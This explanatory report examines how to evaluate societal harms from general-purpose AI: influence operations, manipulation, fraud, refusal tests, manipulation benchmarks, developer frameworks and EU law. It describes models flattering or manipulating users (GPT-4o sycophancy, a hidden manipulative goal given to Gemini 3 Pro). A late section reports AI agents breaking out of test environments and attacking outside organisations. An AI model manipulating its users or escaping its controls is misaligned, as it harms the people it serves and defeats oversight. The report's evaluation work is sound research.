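# Evaluating societal-scale risks of general-purpose AI models on social platforms

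## What is evaluated, and what a developer can and cannot see

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting an email, answering a medical question, making a video or operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts such models with AI specialised for one function. The best-known ones run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and companies build the same models into many other products. Most use is harmless, but some does damage in places the model's developer does not run, such as social media, messaging apps, news sites and email. Evaluating societal-scale risk means estimating how large that damage is, or could become, across a whole population.

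Influence operations, one source of damage, are coordinated attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Storm-1516 is a Russian operation whose contributors include John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who uses AI to create and spread false claims. In *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals, Drawing 55 Million Views*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted five false stories about France that the operation spread between December 2024 and March 2025, in 38,877 posts with 55.8 million views. In the previous four months, the operation had spread one such story, in 938 posts with 845,000 views. NewsGuard interprets the increase as retaliation for President Macron's support for Ukraine, so the increase doesn't measure what AI added.

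Harmful manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's ability to reason. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation prevents proper scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users complained of flattery. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, report that the model validated people in ways that could reinforce doubt, anger or impulsive acts, and they attribute this to training that rewards user satisfaction. The model certainly influenced people by means other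 than good reasons, but it is arguable whether this fits a definition that requires deliberately bypassing their reasoning.

Cyber-enabled abuse covers fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), impersonation, sexual deepfakes and similar harms that people do to others online. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list voice-cloning scams among the new dangers. In one such scam, an employee wired 220,000 euros to a foreign account, believing the boss had authorised it.

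### From the model to the harm

For a model to cause any of these harms, someone must first get it to produce content or take an action, and someone must post or send the result. People must then see it, and each time a real person does is an exposure. Some of them must believe it or act on it, and these individual effects must add up across a population. Estimating the harm requires evidence on every step, and different parties hold that evidence.

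| Link | Evidence | Who holds it | Where it goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | Prompts, outputs, user accounts | The model's developer | Models that people run on their own machines |
| Posted or sent | Posts, posting accounts, networks of accounts | The platform | Private messages and phone calls |
| Shown to people | Views, watch time, recommendations | The platform; outsiders may see a public counter | Copies that people forward privately |
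| Believed or acted on | Beliefs, decisions, money lost | The people targeted | Victims who tell nobody |
| Added up | Change in a population against a baseline | No one, until researchers construct it | Places and periods without a baseline |

A company that runs both a model and a platform, as with Grok on X, could in principle combine the upper rows. Otherwise, model providers and platforms remain separate. EU law also treats them separately, requiring model providers to assess large-scale risks under one act and very large platforms to do so under another.

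One fake news report from December 2025 can be traced through most of the chain. Its maker, a 17-year-old from Burkina Faso, had found a course on YouTube about AI-generated video. His clip shows what appear to be journalists reporting that a colonel has taken power in France. He told the news agency AFP that he wanted advertising money and had settled on AI-made fake news because it drew more traffic (Arab News, *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets*, 2025).

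The interview does not name the tool he used. If it was a commercial service, the company behind it may hold his prompt, the finished clip and his other requests. But a request for a mock bulletin about a coup reads much the same whether the user is planning a comedy sketch or a hoax, and the company's logs don't show what happens to the clip after the user downloads it. If he used an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, there may be no log at all. Developers cannot recall such models after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove their safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring.

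He posted the clip on TikTok on 9 December and shortly afterwards on Facebook. Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site, reports that the same user had spread an earlier fake coup clip, which was made to look like a Radio France Internationale broadcast and got more than 3 million views before it was removed. A model developer would have to search public posts to find this history, which a platform already has in its records.

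AFP reported that the video had more than 12 million views, and heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports twelve million plays on Facebook. These counts don't show how many people watched, in which countries, for how long, or how many noticed the small label warning that the content might be digitally created or altered. The OECD's incident record, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025), describes Facebook's recommendation and moderation systems as central to the video's spread. That is plausible, but only Meta, Facebook's owner, has the logs to check it.

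There is very little evidence about whether people believed the clip. An African head of state wrote to Macron on Facebook to ask what was happening, which the public knows because Macron told the story at an event in Marseille. Meta had declined to remove the clip because it broke no rules. The teenager, who had earned seven euros from it, deleted it himself shortly after French journalists began contacting him.

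The clip's count of twelve million plays does not show whether it lowered anyone's trust in French institutions or added to the anti-French disinformation that already circulates in the Sahel. To find out, someone would need to know what viewers thought before and after watching it, and what else they had seen that week.

Fraud is harder to trace because sending and exposure can both happen in one private phone call, as in a voice-clone scam, which leaves the victim with most of the evidence. Many victims tell no one because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Surveys can sometimes produce a usable estimate of such private harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them, though this figure excludes people who don't know that it happened to them.

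### In-house and external evaluation

An in-house evaluation uses only the developer's own model, test environments and usage records. An external evaluation studies what happens to people, accounts or content outside the developer's systems, even if the developer carries it out. For example, Akbulut and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, but the part of their study that tracks what 10,101 recruited participants believed and did is external.

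The main advantage of testing in-house is control. A tester can send the same request a thousand times, change one word or switch off a safeguard, and compare the responses. Results can come quickly and before release, while the developer can still hold the model back.

Akbulut and colleagues also justify measuring behaviour at that stage by separating process harm from outcome harm. A manipulation attempt does process harm even when it fails, because it tries to subvert a person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action to their own detriment. A developer can reliably observe attempts in advance, but outcomes depend on how people respond. In their experiments, a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics) did not consistently predict its efficacy (how far it changes what people believe or do), so an in-house count of tactics cannot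 be relied on to measure both. They therefore regard benchmarks without people as insufficient for evaluating manipulation. Simulated users help only to the extent that they behave like real people.

After release, a developer can also see what real users, including malicious ones, asked the model for. OpenAI's threat reports draw on this kind of usage record. Usage records don't show what happens to the output once a user copies it elsewhere.

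External evaluation offers realism and scale. It can show whether a scam worked or whether anyone read a post. But its results tend to come late, the model's effects are hard to separate from other influences on the same people, and the platform has to grant access. Experimenters also cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants, so they use mild stand-ins, which raises the question of external validity, or whether the results hold in the settings that matter. This question is harder for pre-release tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on these tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

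Three years earlier, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) had put much of this into a framework in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They drew on the lesson from safety engineering that checking components one by one does not establish that a complex system is safe. They proposed three layers of evaluation and used misinformation to illustrate them. At the capability layer, evaluators test whether a system tends to produce false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people who encounter those statements in a particular application are misled. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on public knowledge or trust in shared media, some of them too small to detect in individual interactions.

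Weidinger and colleagues called capability testing "critical, but insufficient", but most of the safety evaluations known to them in October 2023 were at the capability layer. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, and none tested video, the medium of the coup hoax. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label training data, still uses the framework. It fits social platforms awkwardly because it has no separate layers for posting and exposure, the links for which platforms hold the evidence.

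Evidence about effects on people was still limited at the start of 2025. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Just over a third raised concerns about damage to democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure impact. All nine were one-off lab studies on narrow topics, which tested whether people could tell AI content from human content, whether they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether exposure affected their memory. Failing to spot a fake is not the same as being harmed by it, so the count of nine probably overstates how many studies measured impact.

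That count is now old, and much larger experiments exist, but the reasons behind it remain. Lai and colleagues argue that to measure a change, researchers need a reliable way to detect AI content and a baseline from before the change. They also need to know how contained the system under study is and what else affects it. A hospital that records its use of AI is fairly contained, but a democracy is not, and access to data about it is split among many owners. A baseline is easier to establish for fraud than for influence operations, because people tracked scam losses before generative AI arrived, whereas most earlier work on influence operations consists of unsystematic case studies.

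In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that society could be harmed even if in-house testing worked perfectly and every model passed. They are concerned with sociopolitical risks, which they define as threats to a society's capacity to articulate its interests and realise them through institutions. For example, a million coherent public comments can overwhelm the agency that has to read them, even if each one complies with the usage policy. Unlike a single toxic output, this problem can't be found by checking comments one at a time. They want evaluators to test how such channels perform under load, using measures such as the collapse of throughput, and to study polarisation and the diversity of opinion in simulated publics.

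It seems right that an aggregate can do harm that none of its parts does, but the paper is weaker on how often this happens. Its example of an overwhelmed office is Maricopa County, where a flood of records requests diverted election staff after the 2020 US election. Those requests needed no advanced AI. Its opening example is the robocalls in a cloned voice of President Biden that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024 and urged them to save their vote for November. The calls were impersonation, which developers can at least try to stop with model-level safeguards.

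### The argument that distribution is the bottleneck

Some researchers think generative AI changes little because producing false content was never the hard part. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) again argue that the main difficulty for influence operations is distribution. Their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute used the example of a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and the local fire department soon debunked it, but it still caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to Twitter's verification badges. The hoaxer's badge made the account look like a news organisation, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared the image. An old photograph of a bombing would have worked as well. This is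 an argument about marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what the same people would cause without it.

Simon and Altay (2025) extend the argument to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that AI misinformation matters only if AI helps liars more than it helps reliable sources, the content reaches people, and it then persuades them. They call reach "the main bottleneck", because attention is finite and campaigns already saturate it. People who want falsehoods can already find plenty, so extra supply meets little unmet demand. On persuasion, they cite a field study in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. If this is right, a developer who tests how convincing a model's fake news looks is measuring the factor that matters least.

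The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the sceptics some support. Reaching an audience often costs more than generating content, and AI-generated items make up only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media. That share could be too low, because it includes only AI-generated items that someone both flagged and recognised as AI-made.

The coup video fits the argument less well, because a teenager with an unmonetised Facebook page reached millions of people with it. Kapoor and Narayanan had already pointed out in 2023 that when an algorithm picks what people see, a video's reach depends on its content rather than its creator, and that some synthetic videos had drawn tens of millions of views. On such feeds, cheap production lets people post more videos, and occasionally one spreads widely, though a single viral clip can't show how often.

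They also say their argument does not apply to some harms. A sexual deepfake injures the person it depicts even if it never spreads widely, and a voice-clone scam needs to fool only one person. The cost and difficulty of production did limit these abuses, and AI has lowered both.

There is no such bottleneck when people get information directly from the model. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that millions of people now use chatbots to look up election information as well as to create it, and NewsGuard found leading chatbots repeating Storm-1516's stories about France. These answers reach users without a post, a feed or a public view counter, and the developer, rather than a platform, holds the record of exposure.

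## Choosing the scenario, the comparison and the threshold

Every current general-purpose model can write propaganda, so testing for that ability is of little use. Before running a test, an evaluator has to decide what misuse to study, what to compare the model with and which result would change a decision. These choices can matter as much as the test. In the example below, the same model raises a propaganda team's output fivefold or by a quarter, depending on the comparison.

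### Writing the scenario

A risk scenario is a specific account of how someone could use a model to cause harm. It should name the actor, their resources, their access to the model, the channel, the target and the harm. The table lists these details for an invented covert election campaign.

| Element | Choice in this example | What it settles in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A contractor secretly working for a foreign government | The skills and languages the testers need |
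| Resources | Four staff and a fixed budget for ten weeks | How many people and hours each test team gets |
| Model access | An ordinary paid account with safeguards on | Whether refusals and account bans count |
| Channel | 200 fake accounts on one large platform | The format of the posts and the detection they must survive |
| Target | Young voters in two closely fought regions | Whom to recruit for a study of beliefs |
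| Harm | Some stay at home because they believe a false story that their candidate took bribes | Which belief and which action to measure |

Changing one row can change the result. If the contractor uses an open-weight model instead of a paid account, refusals and bans no longer offer protection, and the testers should remove the safeguards before testing. The target and topic matter too. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that in Google DeepMind's experiments, a model's success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict its success in another. A single manipulation score is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in an election.

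With the details fixed, "can the model write propaganda?" can be made measurable by asking how many more posts this team can keep online with the model than without it, and how many more of the target voters come to believe the bribery story. A developer can answer part of this in-house by giving the same brief to matched teams with and without the model and counting their usable drafts. Measuring how many posts stay online requires evidence from the platform, and measuring changes in belief requires a study with people.

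Suppose, using invented numbers, that the team writes 60 posts a day without AI and 300 a day with the model, or 4,200 and 21,000 over ten weeks. The platform catches 80% of the smaller batch before anyone sees it, and 90% of the larger one because mass posting is easier to spot. That leaves 840 posts without the model and 2,100 with it. If target voters see each surviving post 50 times on average, exposures rise from 42,000 to 105,000. If one exposure in 200 convinces someone new, the model adds 315 believers. If a tenth of them stay at home, the candidate loses about 30 votes.

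So a fivefold gain in production has become a 2.5-fold gain in exposure, with an effect on votes that would matter only in a very close race. These figures illustrate the sceptics' argument about distribution. The weak point in this estimate is the average of 50 views. If a single post spread as widely as the coup video did and target voters saw it two million times, the same rates would give 10,000 believers and 1,000 lost votes. The model has also given the team 2.5 times as many chances for that to happen. The most important number to estimate is therefore the probability that a post spreads so widely, but in-house tests can't measure it.

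Scenarios are limited by what their writers can imagine. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed. He was mainly worried about autonomous AI, but his argument also applies to risks on social platforms. Few evaluators would have imagined a teenager in Burkina Faso faking a coup in France for advertising money. Developers need to use several scenarios and check them against open-ended testing and real incidents.

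### Choosing the comparison

The contractor could run some kind of campaign without the new model, so the evaluator has to decide what the alternative would be. Suppose the team writes 60 posts a day with no AI, 75 if it spends its AI budget on a fifth writer, and 240 with last year's best open-weight model. If the team writes 300 posts a day with the new model, the model multiplies output by 5, 4 or 1.25, depending on which alternative the evaluator chooses.

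The comparison with no AI is the right one for assessing how generative AI as a whole has affected elections, which a legislator may want to know. This comparison gets harder to make every year because voters, moderators and rival campaigns already use AI. The comparison with human staff suits an actor who is choosing between hiring people and subscribing to an AI model, but only if the evaluator takes cost into account. A model that is no more persuasive than a professional writer could still increase the risk if it costs much less.

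A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants the comparison with older or open models, because it measures the marginal risk of that release. The argument for this comparison is strong because a developer controls only its own releases. If the contractor can already download a near-equivalent, withholding the new model protects few voters and denies everyone else its benefits.

The main objection is that harm can grow in small steps, each of which looks acceptable compared with the last. If five successive releases each raise output by 25%, output roughly triples (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05). A developer that tolerates any increase below 30% would approve all five without anyone having decided that tripling was acceptable. Competition makes this worse, since each company can cite the others' models as the baseline.

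Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's procedure for managing severe risks, includes both kinds of comparison. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For misuse, the company measures the additional harm against a baseline without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider other publicly available models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk.

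The company could therefore release a model that reaches a critical level, partly because a rival's model reached that level first. Other models are only one of several factors, and the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI made a similar allowance in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, where it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

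Developers could answer much of the objection by reporting two figures for each release, one comparing it with the best current alternative and the other comparing it with a fixed set of tools from a stated date. The second would show the accumulated increase. It would not directly measure the accumulated harm, because platforms' defences also change, so evaluators would still need to rerun the whole scenario from time to time.

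### Setting the threshold in advance

A threshold is a result that triggers an action the developer has already chosen. Setting it beforehand matters because a company with a launch date can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad result. In the election example, the developer might commit to delaying release if the team keeps at least 50% more posts online with the new model than with the best open-weight one. It might add a second trigger, such as the model's posts convincing at least three percentage points more readers than human-written posts do.

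The study has to be large enough to detect such a result. If about half of participants hold a belief, a study needs roughly 4,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference at the usual significance level. With 500 per group, it can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. A developer that runs the smaller study and finds "no significant difference" has learned very little about whether the model crossed the threshold.

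The burden of proof also matters. A weak test is enough to clear a model if precautions apply only after the model demonstrates a dangerous ability, but it leaves the precautions in force if the developer must be able to rule the ability out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is an example of the stricter rule. The company announced in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

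For manipulation, the two companies have moved in opposite directions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for it in September 2025, and version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, keeps the level but still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in additional harm at a severe scale. Models reach an alert threshold slightly earlier, which prompts a closer assessment and a response plan. King attributes the concern to models' growing skill at natural conversation, and says the company bases its evaluations of models including Gemini 3 Pro on its manipulation tests.

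The framework doesn't quantify "substantially" or list the high-stakes contexts, so an outsider can't tell from it which result would trigger action. The definition also covers changes that occur during interactions with the model, such as when a chatbot talks someone into a bad investment. It fits the contractor's campaign poorly because the voters read posts and may never talk to a model.

OpenAI once rated persuasion as a risk category of its own. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, rated persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats each from low to critical. Only models rated medium or below after safeguards could be deployed. In the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as low for voice and marginally medium for text. The AI-written articles and chatbots were no more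 persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve cases. OpenAI had set the threshold in advance and compared the model with humans, but comparing only persuasiveness leaves out how much cheaper the AI text is.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped persuasion and tracks three areas of capability. It still seems to be the current version. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked. Persuasion would not easily meet the last two criteria, since propaganda is old and opinions tend to shift slowly and can shift back. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools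 for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion even from its framework's list of research categories. He had considered its inclusion one of the best things about the first version, and something other companies' frameworks lacked. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. Google DeepMind also recognises that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it keeps the risk on its list and cites both points only as reasons against costly security measures for the model's weights.

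Dropping the persuasion category probably loses less information than OpenAI's critics fear, because misuse investigations draw on what real campaigns do. But those investigations start after release. OpenAI also gave up its public commitment to stop a launch if a model's measured persuasiveness reached a certain level, and neither the Model Spec nor its usage rules replace that commitment.

### Two duties in EU law

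The EU makes part of this choice for companies. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must show that they comply, either by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks the Code singles out: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI and Google have both signed the Code, so OpenAI has to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

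Signatories must write scenarios for each risk and then analyse it in five ways, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. For the contractor's campaign they would look roughly like this:

- **Model-independent information (Measure 3.1):** records of earlier influence operations, published research and expert opinion.
- **Model evaluations (3.2):** tests of what the model can do and tends to do, including studies of how much it helps people.
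- **Risk modelling (3.3):** the chain from drafts to lost votes, with its assumptions written down.
- **Risk estimation (3.4):** the likelihood and severity of the harm, as numbers, ranges or a reasoned rating.
- **Post-market monitoring (3.5):** evidence after release, which can include misuse reports, monitoring of social media and work by independent evaluators with free access to the model.

The Code also requires the provider to define measurable risk tiers in advance, but lets it choose the thresholds. The tiers must include at least one that none of the provider's own models has reached, and the provider must leave a safety margin for abilities its tests failed to draw out. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

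Fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes are harder to classify. A voice-clone scam need not involve breaking into a computer, so "cyber offence" may not cover it. Providers must also consider wider risks to public safety and fundamental rights, but under that duty they have to identify the scam as a systemic risk themselves.

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) separately requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public health. They must consider how their recommendation and moderation systems, and intentional manipulation through fake or automated accounts, affect these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and mentions prominent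 labels on deepfakes as one option.

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Providers of the most capable models | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Source of the risk | The model's capabilities | The service and how people use it |
| When | Before release and throughout the model's life | Yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact |
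| Outside the duty | Less capable models | Smaller platforms, email, phone calls and private messages |

In the contractor's campaign, the model provider can conclude, perhaps correctly, that its model adds little to what open models offer, and the platform can conclude that 200 accounts produce a tiny share of its traffic. Neither duty requires them to estimate how many extra votes were lost because the model and the platform were used together, or to match the provider's account records with the platform's view counts. The DSA gives vetted researchers a route to platform data, but that data doesn't include the contractor's prompts to the model.

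Some of the gap is due to model size. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties for such models. But a less capable model can still write the contractor's posts. For a model built into a very large platform, a recital of the AI Act partly joins the regimes by presuming that the DSA's risk process satisfies the corresponding model duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

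### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Code's drafting chairs had supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

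The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that there were more than 30 recipients. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties.

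Hacking has since dominated the Commission's publicly known work under these powers. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. A Commission spokesman responded in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission sent both companies requests about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions about how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

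Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies. One legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing.

The extra questions to systemic-risk providers may well cover manipulation, but no publicly reported case concerns it. A hacked company can usually say when the break-in happened and which systems it affected. For an influence operation, the Commission would have to rely much more on the provider's own scenario, comparison and threshold. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups and researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties already rest on providers' own declarations, and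 ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

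## Testing the model inside the developer's systems

Developers can run some tests without involving anyone outside the company. They can send the model requests it should refuse, watch how it treats a user in conversation, or give it tools and see how much of a campaign it can run. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for each new version, and developers usually publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release.

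### Refusal tests

A refusal test checks whether the model turns down harmful requests and still helps with legitimate ones. The evaluator lists what the actor in the scenario would want from the model, then pairs each request with a harmless one that resembles it. For the contractor's election campaign, some pairs might be:

| Harmful request | Harmless look-alike | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by invented local students who repeat the bribery story | Posts for a candidate's official page | Who appears to be speaking, and whether the claim is true |
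| A notice with the wrong polling date | The same notice with the right date | One fact |
| A realistic news bulletin announcing the candidate's arrest | A bulletin for a comedy sketch | Mostly what the user does with it afterwards |

The bulletins are the hardest to grade because, as with the coup clip, the purpose may not be clear from the request. The evaluator has to write down beforehand what counts as a good answer. One option is to accept a sketch that no viewer could mistake for news.

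Without the look-alikes, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In a test with equal numbers of look-alikes and requests that should be refused, that model gets 50%, and so does a model that never refuses. Wrongful refusals also do some harm, for example when a first-time voter can't get an answer about how to register.

People can grade a few hundred answers by hand, but developers often give the job to a second AI model, called the judge, with written instructions. The judge's errors matter most when the tested model rarely fails. Suppose the tested model wrongly helps with 3 of 300 harmful requests, and the judge catches all three but misreads 2% of the proper refusals as failures. The developer will count about nine failures, six of them false, so someone has to read the flagged answers.

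Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of this design that used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but about one of the 600 requests. It is unclear from the combined score whether Sonnet 4.6 helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one.

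A model that has no failures on 300 harmful test requests could still fail on about 1% of similar requests. At that rate, a contractor who sent 300 requests a day would get about three usable drafts a day. This estimate assumes that the contractor's requests resemble the test requests, which is doubtful if the contractor is more careful than the people who wrote the test.

The models did worse in longer conversations. Anthropic also simulated multi-turn conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of influence operations. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in these 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Testing only single requests would have missed nearly all of these failures. The company adds that monitoring and a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) reduce the risk further once the models are in use.

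The system prompt matters when choosing what to test. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did with no system prompt through the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. If the contractor in the scenario would use the API, a score from the consumer site overstates the model's safety.

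Refusal tests are most useful when they compare two versions of a model on the same questions. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on a new set of multi-turn election conversations. Because the set was new, that result isn't comparable with the 94% for Opus 4.7. Newer models can also do worse. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. This is worth knowing before release, though it doesn't show how much harm the extra undesirable answers would do.

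### Why a refusal rate is not a risk estimate

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the contractor's team sends the model 300 requests a day. Only 15 openly ask for something deceptive, and the other 285 ask for a translation, a shorter version or a friendlier tone. If the model refuses all 15, it gets a perfect refusal score. The team then writes those 15 posts by hand, well within the 60 a day it managed without AI, and the model still handles the other 285 requests.

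The developer can't simply refuse the other 285 too, because translators, students and legitimate campaigns send similar requests. Text that is harmless by itself can also be used as part of a deception. The evidence of misuse may be a pattern across many requests or accounts, which testing prompts separately would miss.

Actors can also switch to another model. If the new model refused every request, the contractor's team could use the best open-weight model instead, and the team's output would fall only from 300 posts a day to 240. Evaluators could not infer the size of this reduction from a refusal score of 100%.

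A bad score on a refusal test can also mislead, by overstating the risk. A model that readily writes a false post adds little risk if the actor could have written an equally good one in two minutes, or if the developer bans the account the same day. To estimate risk, an evaluator needs to know at least how many attempts are made, what share succeed, how much advantage the model gives over the actor's alternatives, and what happens to the output after it leaves the model. A refusal test measures only the share that succeed, and only for the requests included in the test.

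People have continued to misuse Claude while it has scored highly on tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations, scams and fraud. These cases show that some people with such aims found Claude worth trying in the same months that it passed its election tests almost perfectly. They don't prove the refusal tests wrong, since the company did catch these actors.

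### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

Refusal tests mostly measure whether a model will help a user harm someone else. A model can also manipulate its own user, perhaps because a company has given it a sales target or because its training rewarded flattery. Behaviour benchmarks test for this by giving many models the same prompts and counting how often each one shows a behaviour from a set list.

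DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025, has 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulative design. These kinds include flattery, attempts to keep the user coming back, and "sneaking", in which the model quietly changes the meaning of a text the user asked it to rephrase. Other AI models read the answers and mark whether the behaviour is present. The score is how often the behaviour appears, so a developer can see whether a new version flatters users more than the last one. But each prompt gets only one reply, so the test would not detect flattery that builds up over weeks of conversation.

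PersuSafety (Liu et al., 2025) evaluates models over whole conversations. It first tests whether a model refuses an unethical persuasion task. A model that accepts then tries to persuade a second AI model playing the target, and a judge checks the transcript for 15 unethical strategies. The benchmark also varies the pressure on the persuader, which is useful because a model that behaves well by default may behave differently when given an incentive. Most of the eight models in the study had serious problems, including failing to recognise harmful tasks.

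Using an AI model as the target makes such tests fast and safe. The tests can show whether the persuader escalates when the target hesitates, but they don't show whether a person would have given in, because a simulated target may be too agreeable or may argue patiently where a person would close the window. Akbulut and colleagues object more generally that many of these benchmarks use games or staged contests between attacker and defender, which are very different from the open-ended decisions about health, money and politics in which manipulation does damage.

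Instructions also change the result. In their study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they prescribed no tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The first condition is closer to what a malicious user would write, and the second is closer to what an ordinary business might put into a customer-service bot. Readers can learn very little from a single manipulation rate if the developer doesn't also publish the instructions it gave the model.

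Google's system-card evidence on manipulation comes from this line of work. The Gemini 3 Pro model card reported results from experiments with people, and the later paper added counts of manipulative tactics. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to publish a comparable figure. Anthropic's election figures count appropriate responses, while Google's measure changes in people, so readers can't rank the three companies' models on influence.

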